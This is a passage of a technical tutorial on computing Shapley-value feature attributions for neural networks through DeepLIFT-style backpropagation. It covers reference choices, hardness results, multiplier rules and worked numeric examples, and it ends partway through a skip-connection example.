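# Computing Shapley-value feature attributions for neural networks by backpropagation

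## What is a Shapley attribution, and why is it costly for a neural network?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one output of a model. If a network predicts a patient's risk of death from age, blood pressure and a few dozen other measurements, its attributions divide that prediction into a part for each measurement. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to divide a prediction, and the results often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It attributes much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the point of comparison and the meaning of a missing feature.

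Shapley attributions use a rule from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its joint earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. He proposed giving each member the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the group could form. For a model, the features are the members and the output is the amount to divide. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this approach SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), and most of the software and literature now uses that name.

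### The formula

The formula needs something to compare the explained input with. A reference is an input that stands for "feature absent" (many papers say "baseline"). A coalition is a subset S of the features that keep their actual values while all the others take the reference's values. Write v(S) for the model's output on that mixed input. With n features, collected in the set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

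```
φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition S. The first is a weight, and it comes from counting: of the n! orders in which the features could arrive, exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! have the members of S before i and everything else after it. Summing over orders directly therefore gives the same number:

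```
φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders π of  [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],   P = the features that precede i in π
```

Efficiency means that the values of all features sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the reference. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. The null player property means that a feature that never changes a coalition's output gets a value of zero. Linearity means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of their Shapley values.

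No other rule has all four properties, which is the usual argument for preferring Shapley values. This argument is weaker than it looks because the properties don't determine which game v to use. They hold relative to whichever v one picks, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

### A network small enough to do by hand

Take the network y = ReLU(ReLU(2·x1 − x2) − 0.25). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input to explain is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). Two features make four coalitions:

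| Features present | Mixed input | 2·x1 − x2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.75 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |

The Shapley values average over two orders. If x1 arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.75, and x2 then lowers it to 0.75, so x2 contributes −1. If x2 arrives first, the output stays at 0 because the inner ReLU outputs zero with or without x2, and x1 then raises the output to 0.75. So x1 gets (1.75 + 0.75)/2 = 1.25 and x2 gets (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. They sum to 0.75, as efficiency requires.

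Feature x2 contributes −1 or 0, depending on whether x1 is already present. A single comparison between the input and the reference would not show this dependence, and neither would removing one feature at a time from the full input.

### What "absent" can mean

A trained network needs a number in every input slot, so removing a feature means substituting something for it.

The simplest substitute is the value from one fixed reference, as in the table above. This takes one run of the network per coalition and involves no estimation. But the reference is often arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on it. With (1, 0) as the reference instead of (0, 0), the same network at the same input gives x1 a value of 0 and x2 a value of −1. Chen and colleagues give a linear model with a gender feature and an all-zeros reference. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 when zero encodes male and −10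 when zero encodes female, although the two models make identical predictions. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explained an image classifier with an all-black image as the reference and found that dark pixels got little credit even where they plainly mattered. Averaging over 1,000 random training images instead gave those pixels a large share of the credit.

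That average is the marginal Shapley value. Here v(S) is the mean output when the absent features take their values from each member of a background set in turn. By linearity, the marginal Shapley values are the averages of the single-reference ones, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) states for this setting. The attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the background set. The background set determines what the output is compared with, so changing it can change the attributions. In a model of 15-year mortality, the same team compared an older man first with the general population and then with other older men. In the second comparison, the contribution of gender disappeared, that of age shrank, and that of physical activity grew.

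The third option is to define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the expected output over data points that share the coalition's actual values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way and simplified the computation with two assumptions. If the present and absent features are independent, the conditional value equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, a single reference at the feature means is enough.

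Without those assumptions, the conditional version is hard to estimate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated across the coalitions. Looking up matching rows in the data soon fails because few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, an example from the survey by Chen and colleagues, and fewer still also match on ten other features. The alternatives mostly involve fitting another model, whose errors are hard to check. Fast methods for neural networks therefore use a single reference or a background set, which requires no model besides the network itself. DeepLIFT sends modified derivatives backward through the network and works relative to one reference. In current practice, DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over a background set.

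Marginal sampling has a drawback when features are correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally common, and we again explain the worked network's output at (1, 1). With those two points as the background set, the marginal values are 0.625 for x1 and −0.25 for x2. The conditional values are both 0.1875, because each feature determines the other. The negative score for x2 comes entirely from the output of 1.75 at (1, 0), an input that never occurs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that marginal sampling frequently creates such impossible combinations and can mislead when correlation is strong, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that it can inflate the apparent importance of correlated variables.

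The conditional version has the opposite fault, in that it can credit a feature the model never uses. In one mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input, conditional values still ranked body mass index as important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the attribution. Marginal values show what a network's function responds to, which is what someone debugging it wants to know. But spreading credit to correlated features may be useful for checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through proxies. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* calls the choice "not a settled matter", which seems right. The paper argues for conditional values but grants that marginal values have a principled interpretation as interventions on the model's inputs.

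### The cost of exact values

With n features there are 2^n coalitions, and each needs one run of the network per reference. The same outputs serve every feature, so the number of runs isn't also multiplied by n. Explaining one input with 20 features and 100 references takes about 105 million runs. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, and 2^784 has 237 digits. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) tested the enumeration routine in the standard shap software library with 100 references on a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The routine ran out of memory on every dataset with more than 2^20 coalitions.

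Almost certainly, no algorithm can avoid the enumeration for neural networks in general. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that the problem is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units, which have a smooth, S-shaped activation function, even when all features are independent. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle, where any one solution is easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and therefore at least as hard as NP-complete problems, which involve deciding only whether a solution exists.

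By efficiency, the Shapley values sum to the output minus the model's expected output, so a fast way to compute the values would also give a fast way to compute the expected output. But computing the expected output is #P-hard even for a single sigmoid unit with uniformly distributed inputs. Conversely, a modest number of expected-output computations, under altered feature probabilities, is enough to recover the Shapley values, so the two problems are equally hard. For linear regression and decision trees, the expected output is easy to compute, and so are the Shapley values when the features are independent.

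This argument does not apply to a single reference, where the "expected output" is just one run of the network, but the problem is still hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm computes single-reference values for sigmoid networks unless P = co-NP, which few complexity theorists believe. For ReLU networks, the problem is already hard with one unit. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (Yamazaki and Matsui, 2025) studies the game v(S) = max(0, sum of the weights in S − threshold). This is also the single-reference game of one ReLU unit with positive weights and a negative bias, explained at an input of all ones against a reference of all zeros.

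Their proof encodes in the attributions the old problem of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The doubled numbers serve as weights, one extra feature has weight 1, and the threshold is just above half the total of the doubled numbers. The extra feature's Shapley value is below 1/2 exactly when an equal split exists. The list 1, 2, 3 has one (1 + 2 = 3), and it gives weights 2, 4, 6 and 1, a threshold of 7, and a value of 5/12. The list 1, 2, 4 has none, and it gives weights 2, 4, 8 and 1, a threshold of 8, and a value of exactly 1/2. Deciding whether an equal split exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the attribution is below 1/2 is too. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves #P-hardness even for binarized networks (those whose weights and activations take only two values) with a single hidden layer.

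A method that makes one backward pass per reference runs in polynomial time, so it cannot return exact Shapley values on every ReLU network unless P = NP.

These are worst-case results, though, so a particular network may be easier to explain. Boetius and colleagues split the set of coalitions into groups and computed guaranteed bounds on the output within each group. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, with the image cut into 64 patches and a reference of zeros, they obtained the exact Shapley values over 2^64 coalitions in 34 seconds. This worked because the output was constant across many coalitions. On three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, the same method failed to reach tight bounds.

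The results also leave room for approximation, usually by sampling. The simplest version draws random orders, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each changes the output; the average over many orders approaches the Shapley values. In the worked network, a single order gives either (1.75, −1) or (0.75, 0), so a small sample can be noisy. To reduce the number of runs, Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their outputs. For the one-unit ReLU game, Yamazaki and Matsui proved that a number of random orders proportional to n² guarantees a chosen relative error with a chosen probability. But Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that, under standard assumptions, no efficient random method can guarantee a small relative error for some simple logical formulas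 (an "or" of several "and" clauses). Sampling also uses only the network's outputs, even though anyone who holds the network can inspect every operation inside it.

### Forward and backward passes

A computation graph represents those operations as nodes, with arrows that carry each result to the next operation that uses it and no path that loops back. The example network is a chain of four operations: a = 2·x1 − x2, h = ReLU(a), b = h − 0.25 and y = ReLU(b). A forward pass computes the nodes from input to output. At (x1, x2) = (1, 1), it gives a = 1, h = 1, b = 0.75 and y = 0.75.

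A backward pass runs from the output to the inputs and computes derivatives. It starts with 1 at the output and multiplies by the local derivative of each operation it crosses. At (1, 1) both ReLUs receive positive numbers, so each has derivative 1, and subtracting 0.25 also has derivative 1. The last step, back through 2·x1 − x2, multiplies by 2 for x1 and by −1 for x2, so the gradient is (2, −1). This procedure is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and its best-known case is backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. It computes the derivatives for all inputs at once, using a small multiple of the computation a forward pass needs, regardless of the number of features.

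Gradient times input turns a gradient into an attribution by multiplying each derivative by its feature's value. For the worked network, it gives 2·1 = 2 and −1·1 = −1, but the exact Shapley values are 1.25 and −0.5. Its attributions also sum to 1, when they should sum to 0.75, the change in the output.

Removing the −0.25 would make the attributions sum to the output, but the split between the inputs would still be wrong. For ReLU(ReLU(2·x1 − x2)), gradient times input still gives (2, −1), which sums to the output of 1, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. With the −0.25 in place, the sum is off by a quarter because the derivative at (1, 1) describes the network only near that point, where the outer ReLU is on. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), that unit outputs zero until h passes 0.25. DeepLIFT keeps the backward pass but replaces each such derivative with a multiplier, which is a ratio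 of changes between the reference and the input.

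## How does a backward pass turn differences from a reference into attributions?

In the worked network, each value feeds only one later operation, so the backward pass multiplies the derivatives along a single route from that value to the output. Most networks branch, so an early value can reach the output by many routes. The chain rule gives the derivative of the output with respect to that value by multiplying the local derivatives along each route and adding the products. A local derivative is the derivative of one operation's result with respect to one of its inputs.

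### All the derivatives in one pass

Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, works through a graph with three operations. The first computes u2 from u0 and u1, the second computes u3 from u1 and u2, and the third computes the output u4 from u2 and u3. Write d42 for the local derivative of u4 with respect to u2, and so on. The input u0 reaches the output by two routes and u1 by three:

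```
∂u4/∂u0 = d42·d20 + d43·d32·d20
∂u4/∂u1 = d42·d21 + d43·d32·d21 + d43·d31
```

This takes only seven multiplications here. But in a network with ten fully connected hidden layers of 100 units, each input reaches the output by 100^10 routes, even though there are only 90,000 connections between the hidden layers.

Reverse mode avoids listing the routes. It keeps one number per node, ū_j, the derivative of the output with respect to u_j. The pass starts with ū = 1 at the output and works backward with a single formula:

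```
ū_j = Σ over every operation i that uses u_j of  ū_i · d_ij
```

In Griewank's graph this gives ū3 = d43, then ū2 = d42 + ū3·d32, then ū1 = ū2·d21 + ū3·d31 and ū0 = ū2·d20. This takes four multiplications instead of seven, because ū2 is computed once and used for both inputs. Each ū_i on the right of the formula must be complete before it is used, which constrains the order in which nodes are visited. Each local derivative is used once, so the work grows with the number of connections in the graph rather than the number of routes.

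We can also see the saving by writing each layer's local derivatives as a matrix. The gradient is the product of these matrices, and the last one has a single row because the network has a single output. Multiplying from the output end (reverse mode) keeps every intermediate result to one row, while multiplying from the input end (forward mode) carries a matrix with one column per input feature. The advantage of reverse mode therefore depends on having few outputs, since computing attributions for ten class scores requires doing the backward work ten times.

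### How much the pass costs

Estimating the gradient of a function with n inputs by nudging each input in turn takes n + 1 runs (*How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026) and gives only an approximation. For a 784-pixel image, that is 785 runs.

Baur and Strassen (1983) proved in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* that computing a function built from the four arithmetic operations together with all its partial derivatives takes at most 4 times as many operations as computing the function alone. Suppose a program computes the function with A additions or subtractions, S multiplications by constants, and M other multiplications or divisions. Computing the derivatives as well brings the totals to at most 2A + M additions or subtractions, 2S multiplications by constants, and 3M other multiplications or divisions, or 2A + 2S + 4M operations overall. If only the operations in M are counted,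 the factor is 3.

Many later sources give 5 instead, including Griewank's *On Automatic Differentiation* (1989) and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), which attributes the figure to Baur and Strassen. The two figures differ in which additions are counted. A product v·w takes one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for each factor. Counting an addition for each of the two backward results brings the total to 5. But the first result to arrive at a node has nothing to be added to, and leaving out those additions lowers the bound to 4.

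For attributions, the ratio of operations needed to compute the function and its derivatives together to those needed for the function alone is usually even smaller. A trained network's weights are constants, so its linear layers use only additions and multiplications by constants, and the ratio is about 2. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the ratio below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Measured running times also depend on hardware and memory traffic.

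The 1983 theorem does not cover ReLU, because ReLU is not an arithmetic operation and has no derivative at zero. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for programs with such kinks, the backward pass still takes at most a constant multiple of the forward pass's computation. The proof uses the usual convention of picking a fixed value, such as 0, for the derivative at the kink. The constant depends on the individual operations and how many arguments each takes, but not on the number of inputs to the network.

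The backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward pass in reverse order, so in the simplest implementation memory use grows with the number of operations. Programs can use less memory by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest, but this takes more time.

### From derivatives to multipliers

In the backward formula, d_ij does not have to be a derivative. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which replaces the derivative with a different number.

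DeepLIFT first runs the network on both the reference and the input and records the value of every node each time. For a node t, write Δt for its value at the input minus its value at the reference. A contribution C(x→t) is the part of Δt that the method assigns to the change in x. The contributions from all the nodes that feed t must sum to Δt, which is efficiency applied to one node instead of to the whole network. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

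```
m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx
```

If x feeds several nodes y_j, and these in turn feed the output z, the chain rule for multipliers is

```
m(x→z) = Σ_j  m(x→y_j) · m(y_j→z)
```

This is the backward formula again, with multipliers in place of local derivatives, so a single pass yields the multiplier of every input feature. The last step turns multipliers into attributions:

```
φ_i = m(x_i→output) · (x_i − r_i)
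```

where r_i is the feature's reference value. A feature that equals its reference value gets an attribution of zero. The extra work beyond an ordinary gradient is a forward pass on the reference and a few operations per unit, so one reference costs the equivalent of a few runs of the network.

An example from Shrikumar and colleagues, equivalent to the function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), shows why finite differences help. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. But the output is constant once i1 + i2 exceeds 1, so both derivatives at (1, 1) are zero. Resetting only one input to 0 also leaves the output unchanged. DeepLIFT instead compares the values at the two end points. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier, the ratio of the output change to the input change, is 0.5. Each input therefore gets an attribution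 of 0.5.

Guided backpropagation altered the backward pass before DeepLIFT did. It discards any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU, so it can miss inputs that push the output down. It also assigns zero attribution to both inputs in the example above.

### Linear operations and activations

A method of this kind needs one rule for each operation that can appear in the graph. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives rules in a form that a programmer can implement. Its software explains networks stored in ONNX, an open file format for trained models. The table below lists the main rules, with a subscript 0 for values at the reference.

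| Operation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, convolution, average pooling | the weight, as in the ordinary gradient |
| Activation f(x) | (f(x) − f(x₀)) / (x − x₀), or f′(x) when x and x₀ nearly coincide |
| Product p·q, both dependent on the input | (q + q₀)/2 for p, and (p + p₀)/2 for q |
| Maximum over a window | change in the maximum / change at one chosen position; zero elsewhere |

Linear operations need no modification, because a change of Δx in an input with weight w changes the result by exactly w·Δx, however large Δx is. The constant term of a layer is the same at the input and the reference, so it cancels and gets no attribution. Convolution is a weighted sum that reuses a few weights across an image, and its backward step is also a convolution. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a 2-by-2 filter slides over a 4-by-4 image and produces a 3-by-3 result. The backward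 step pads the incoming 3-by-3 multipliers with a border of zeros and convolves them with the flipped filter, which gives each pixel the sum of its effects on all the windows that contain it. Average pooling divides the incoming multiplier equally among the positions in the window. For concatenation, the backward step splits the incoming multipliers among the inputs that were joined.

The Rescale rule covers activations such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, which take one number and return one number. Because there is only one input, the whole change in the output is attributed to it, so the multiplier must be the change in output divided by the change in input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that DeepLIFT with this rule is the same as ordinary backpropagation with the derivatives of the activations replaced by these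 multipliers. Programmers can therefore implement it in an existing automatic differentiation library without changing anything else.

For the worked network, the two forward passes and the Rescale rule give:

| Operation | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Difference | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2·x1 − x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 for x1, −1 for x2 |
| h = ReLU(a) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = h − 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
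| y = ReLU(b) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Multiplying from the bottom row up gives 0.75·1·1·2 = 1.5 for x1 and 0.75·1·1·(−1) = −0.75 for x2. Both inputs changed by 1, so these are also the attributions, and they sum to 0.75, the change in the output. Gradient times input gave 2 and −1. The only difference is that it used the outer ReLU's derivative of 1 instead of its multiplier of 0.75.

### When a unit barely changes

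The Rescale ratio becomes 0/0 when a unit has the same input in both runs. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the ordinary derivative there, since the ratio approaches it as the difference shrinks.

Setting the multiplier to zero would also keep the sum of the attributions correct, but it can give zero attribution to features that affect the output. For example, if y = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0), the ReLU receives 1 both times because the two changes cancel. A zero multiplier gives both features an attribution of 0, while using the ordinary derivative as the multiplier gives 1 and −1, which are the exact Shapley values in this case.

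Software therefore has to test whether the difference is close to zero. For the sigmoid, Zhao and colleagues give the condition for using the ordinary derivative as x − r < 10⁻⁶, where x is the unit's input for the explained data and r is its input for the reference. Taken literally, this condition would apply the ordinary derivative to every unit whose input is lower than at the reference, however large the difference, because it omits the absolute value.

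Using the derivative at the current input as the multiplier can miss some or all of the change in output. If a sigmoid unit's input falls from 2 to −2, its output falls by 0.76, so the correct multiplier is 0.76/4 = 0.19. The derivative at −2 is 0.105, which accounts for a fall of only 0.42. With a ReLU, the whole change can be missed. If the input and reference in the worked network are swapped, so that (0, 0) is explained against the reference (1, 1), the outer ReLU's input falls from 0.75 to −0.25 and the output falls by 0.75. The ReLU's derivative at −0.25 is 0, so both features would get zero attribution.

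The omission is almost certainly an error in the printed formula, not in the software. Zhao and colleagues compared their attributions for 500 images with those of the shap library. For three of four networks, at least 96.6% of the values agreed to within about one part in 100,000. Such close agreement would hardly be possible if the software used the wrong multiplier for every unit whose input was below its reference value. The condition in the appendix should include the absolute value, |x − r| < 10⁻⁶.

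### Separating positive and negative changes

Rescale treats the change in a unit's input as a single quantity, which can hide an interaction between features. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). When the input is (3, 2) and the reference is (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise by 1, so its multiplier is 1. Rescale therefore attributes 3 − 3 = 0 to i1 and 2 to i2. But an even split seems more reasonable, because the minimum would be zero if either input were set to its reference value.

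The RevealCancel rule splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δ⁺, the sum of everything that pushed it up, and a negative part Δ⁻, the sum of everything that pushed it down. It treats them as two players who can arrive in either order, and gives each its average effect:

```
f⁺ = ½·[f(x₀ + Δ⁺) − f(x₀)] + ½·[f(x₀ + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − f(x₀ + Δ⁻)]
f⁻ = ½·[f(x₀ + Δ⁻) − f(x₀)] + ½·[f(x₀ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − f(x₀ + Δ⁺)]
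```

The two multipliers are f⁺/Δ⁺ and f⁻/Δ⁻. In the minimum example, Δ⁺ is 3 and Δ⁻ is −2. The positive part's effect is f⁺ = (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the negative part's is f⁻ = (0 − 2)/2 = −1. The attributions are therefore split evenly, with 3 − 2 = 1 for i1 and 1 for i2.

In the example network, x1 raises the inner ReLU's input by 2 and x2 lowers it by 1. Adding the positive part first raises the output by 2, and adding it after the negative part raises the output by 1, so its average effect is 1.5. Adding the negative part first leaves the output unchanged, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its average effect is −0.5.

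We can treat the remaining step, y = ReLU(h − 0.25), as one activation applied to h, with these two parts as its inputs. The positive part raises y by 1.25 if it is added first and by 0.75 if it is added second, which averages to 1.0. The negative part changes y by 0 if it is added first and by −0.5 if it is added second, which averages to −0.25. RevealCancel gives (1.0, −0.25), which again sums to 0.75.

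This result depends on keeping the two parts separate between the ReLUs. The linear rule printed by Shrikumar and colleagues sorts changes by the sign of each unit's total contribution. If an implementation treats the subtraction of 0.25 as a separate linear layer, this rule merges the two parts into a single rise of 1 in h. The outer ReLU then has a multiplier of 0.75, as under Rescale, and the attributions become (1.125, −0.375). So two implementations of RevealCancel can give different attributions for the same function just because one folds a constant into the activation. None of these pairs equals the exact values of 1.25 and −0.5, because the rules average over orders within single units at most, not over the whole network.

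Chen and colleagues' *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes Rescale and RevealCancel as members of one family. Each method splits a unit's inputs into K groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups are possible, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with K.

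RevealCancel's finer split did better in the original experiments, though not in every case. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then used attributions to choose up to 157 pixels to erase from an image to turn one digit into another. Across 1,000 images of the original digit, erasing the pixels chosen using RevealCancel shifted the network's output further towards the target digit than erasing those chosen using the other backpropagation methods. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse.

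They also trained a network on simulated DNA sequences, where one task was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. As in the minimum example, both inputs matter, but Rescale sometimes missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers as well added noise. This can happen when a unit stays off. Suppose ReLU(x − 5) receives a positive part of 6 and a negative part of −4 from a reference of 0. The output stays at zero, so Rescale assigns nothing, while RevealCancel assigns 0.5 and −0.5. If the unit is off because it detected nothing, those two values are noise. The two experiments are evidence about usefulness, but neither measured how close the attributions were to exact Shapley values.

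### Max pooling and products

Max pooling replaces each window of an image or feature map with its largest value. The ordinary gradient assigns all the credit to the position that currently holds the maximum. If that position's value differs from its reference by a different amount than the maximum does, the attributions don't sum to the change in the maximum. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to improve on the ordinary gradient for max pooling.

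The rule in ONNXExplainer, which Zhao and colleagues credit to Lundberg and Lee, makes the contributions add up to the change in the window's maximum. It assigns all of a rise to the position that holds the maximum in the current input, and all of a fall to the position that held it at the reference. The multiplier is that contribution divided by the change in the position's value. For example, if a window goes from (0, 2) at the reference to (3, 1), the maximum rises from 2 to 3, so the first position gets a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 1/3, and the second gets a contribution of 0.

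The division never divides by zero. When the maximum rises, the new maximum exceeds every value in the reference window, including the one at its own position, so that position must have risen too. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the maximum falls. The contributions therefore sum to the change in the maximum, but they needn't be Shapley values. In this window the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because the second position's fall from 2 to 1 would lower the maximum if the first had stayed at 0.

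The printed test for max pooling also lacks an absolute value. It sets the multiplier to zero when x − r < 10⁻⁷. Read literally, this would remove all credit whenever the maximum is lower for the input than for the reference, because x − r is then always negative at the chosen position.

Some networks multiply two values that both depend on the input. EfficientNetB0, one of the image classifiers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, has 16 such multiplications. If only one factor depends on the input, the other is a constant weight and the linear rule applies. If both do, the two factors can be treated as two players. Let p go from p₀ to p and q from q₀ to q. If p changes first, the product changes by (p − p₀)·q₀. If p changes second, it changes by (p − p₀)·q. The average is

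```
C(p) = (p − p₀) · (q + q₀)/2,   so   m(p) = (q + q₀)/2
```

and by symmetry m(q) = (p + p₀)/2. The multiplier for one factor is thus the mean of the other factor's two values, where the ordinary derivative would use only its current value. If p goes from 1 to 3 and q from 2 to 4, the product rises by 10. The rule assigns 2·3 = 6 to p and 2·2 = 4 to q. Ordinary derivatives would assign 2·4 = 8 and 2·3 = 6, a total of 14.

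The pass also needs a starting point, and the last layer is often a poor choice. Classifiers usually end in a sigmoid or a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid applied to x1 + x2, with a reference of (0, 0). At (50, 0), the probability is almost 1, and x1 gets an attribution of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability can hardly rise further, so each feature gets only 0.25, although x1 now contributes twice as much to the score. They prefer to start from the score before the sigmoid or softmax is applied. For a softmax, where each probability depends on the scores of all classes, they also subtract each feature's mean attribution across all classes from its attribution for each class.

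### Why the attributions sum to the change in output

Each rule above divides all of the change in an operation's output among its inputs. Efficiency for the whole network follows by induction backward through the layers.

Number the layers from 0 (the input features) to L (the output). Write Δu_j for the change in unit j of a layer and m_j for its multiplier to the output. The claim is that in every layer, Σ_j m_j·Δu_j equals Δy, the change in the output. At layer L there is only the output itself, with a multiplier of 1, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds for some layer with units j, and let i run over the units of the layer before. Then

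```
Σ_i m_i·Δu_i  =  Σ_i ( Σ_j m(i→j)·m_j )·Δu_i      chain rule for multipliers
              =  Σ_j m_j · ( Σ_i m(i→j)·Δu_i )     swap the order of the sums
              =  Σ_j m_j · Δu_j                     each rule divides Δu_j completely
              =  Δy                                 the claim for the later layer
```

At layer 0 the terms m_i·Δu_i are the attributions, so they sum to Δy, as efficiency requires. The proof also covers a connection that skips layers if each layer in between copies the value. With RevealCancel, the positive and negative parts of a unit count as two units. The only approximation is using ordinary derivatives for tiny differences, and the resulting error is negligible.

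The proof requires only that each rule divide the whole difference among its inputs, so it places little constraint on each input's share. For the worked network, the attributions (1.5, −0.75), (1.0, −0.25) and (1.125, −0.375) all sum to the correct total of 0.75. A wrong total reliably indicates a bug, but attributions that sum correctly may still be far from the Shapley values.

### Chains of networks, trees and linear models

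The proof makes few assumptions, so the same scheme can connect whole models instead of layers. Chen and colleagues call this the generalised rescale rule. It applies when one model's outputs are the next model's inputs, even if some of the models are decision trees, which have no useful derivatives.

Start with the last model and compute its attributions ψ for its own inputs, using any efficient method that suits that kind of model. Chen and colleagues use DeepLIFT with Rescale for networks, exact Shapley values for linear models, and TreeSHAP, a fast exact algorithm, for trees. Each of those inputs is an output q of an earlier model. Dividing ψ_q by the change Δ_q in that output gives a multiplier. The earlier model's own attributions, written φ_p→q for the part of Δ_q that its input p contributed, then pass the credit back:

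```
ψ_p = Σ_q  φ_p→q · ( ψ_q / Δ_q )
```

Suppose an applicant's credit score is 100 points above the reference, and its attribution in a bank's model is a 0.20 increase in approval probability. The multiplier is 0.20 divided by 100, or 0.002 per point. If the attributions in the scoring company's model are 80 points for payment history and 20 for the age of the accounts, multiplying them by 0.002 gives attributions of 0.16 and 0.04 for the bank's approval probability.

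When Δ_q is zero, Chen and colleagues set the ratio to zero. This loses no attribution as long as unchanged inputs to the later model receive zero attribution, which holds for Rescale and for exact single-reference Shapley values. However, as in the ReLU example with cancelling changes, the rule can then miss features whose effects on q cancel. When Δ_q is nonzero, the contributions φ_p→q sum to Δ_q over p, so each step preserves the total attribution. This is the same induction as above, with models in place of layers.

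In the credit example, the bank and the scoring company don't have to show each other their models. The bank sends the company the attribution for the score, and the company divides it among its own features. Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with home-loan data, feeding a fraud score from boosted trees and a credit score from a neural network into a bank's boosted-tree model. The combined attributions showed, for instance, that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, which the bank could not see from its own attributions. The institutions do have to cooperate and agree on references.

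The last model in the chain can also be a loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The attributions then show which features made the prediction better or worse. Chen and colleagues tested this on a mortality model by converting body weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights led to many wrong predictions for people who had died, and the loss attributions exposed the error. They did not expose it clearly for survivors, because the inflated weights only made the model's correct predictions more confident.

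## In what order must the computation graph be traversed?

A node's multiplier is the sum of contributions from every operation that uses the node's value. If a program propagates the multiplier further back before adding them all, the attributions will be wrong. So the order in which the program visits the operations matters whenever the network branches.

The backward pass must traverse the graph in reverse topological order, visiting each operation after all the operations that use its result. Such an order always exists because a computation graph has no loops.

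### An error with a skip connection

The worked network is a chain, so it allows only one order. A skip connection, which carries a value past one or more operations, creates a choice. Take this network with output c:

```
a = 2·x1 − x2,   b = ReLU(a),   c = a + b
```

All three values are 0 at the reference (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), a and b are 1 and c is 2. The addition passes its multiplier of 1 to both a and b, and the ReLU also has a multiplier of 1. So a receives 1 directly from c and another 1 through b, which makes 2. Multiplying by the weights gives attributions of 4 and −2, which sum to 2, the change in the output. (The exact Shapley values are 3.5 and −1.5, so the right order does not make the attributions exact.)

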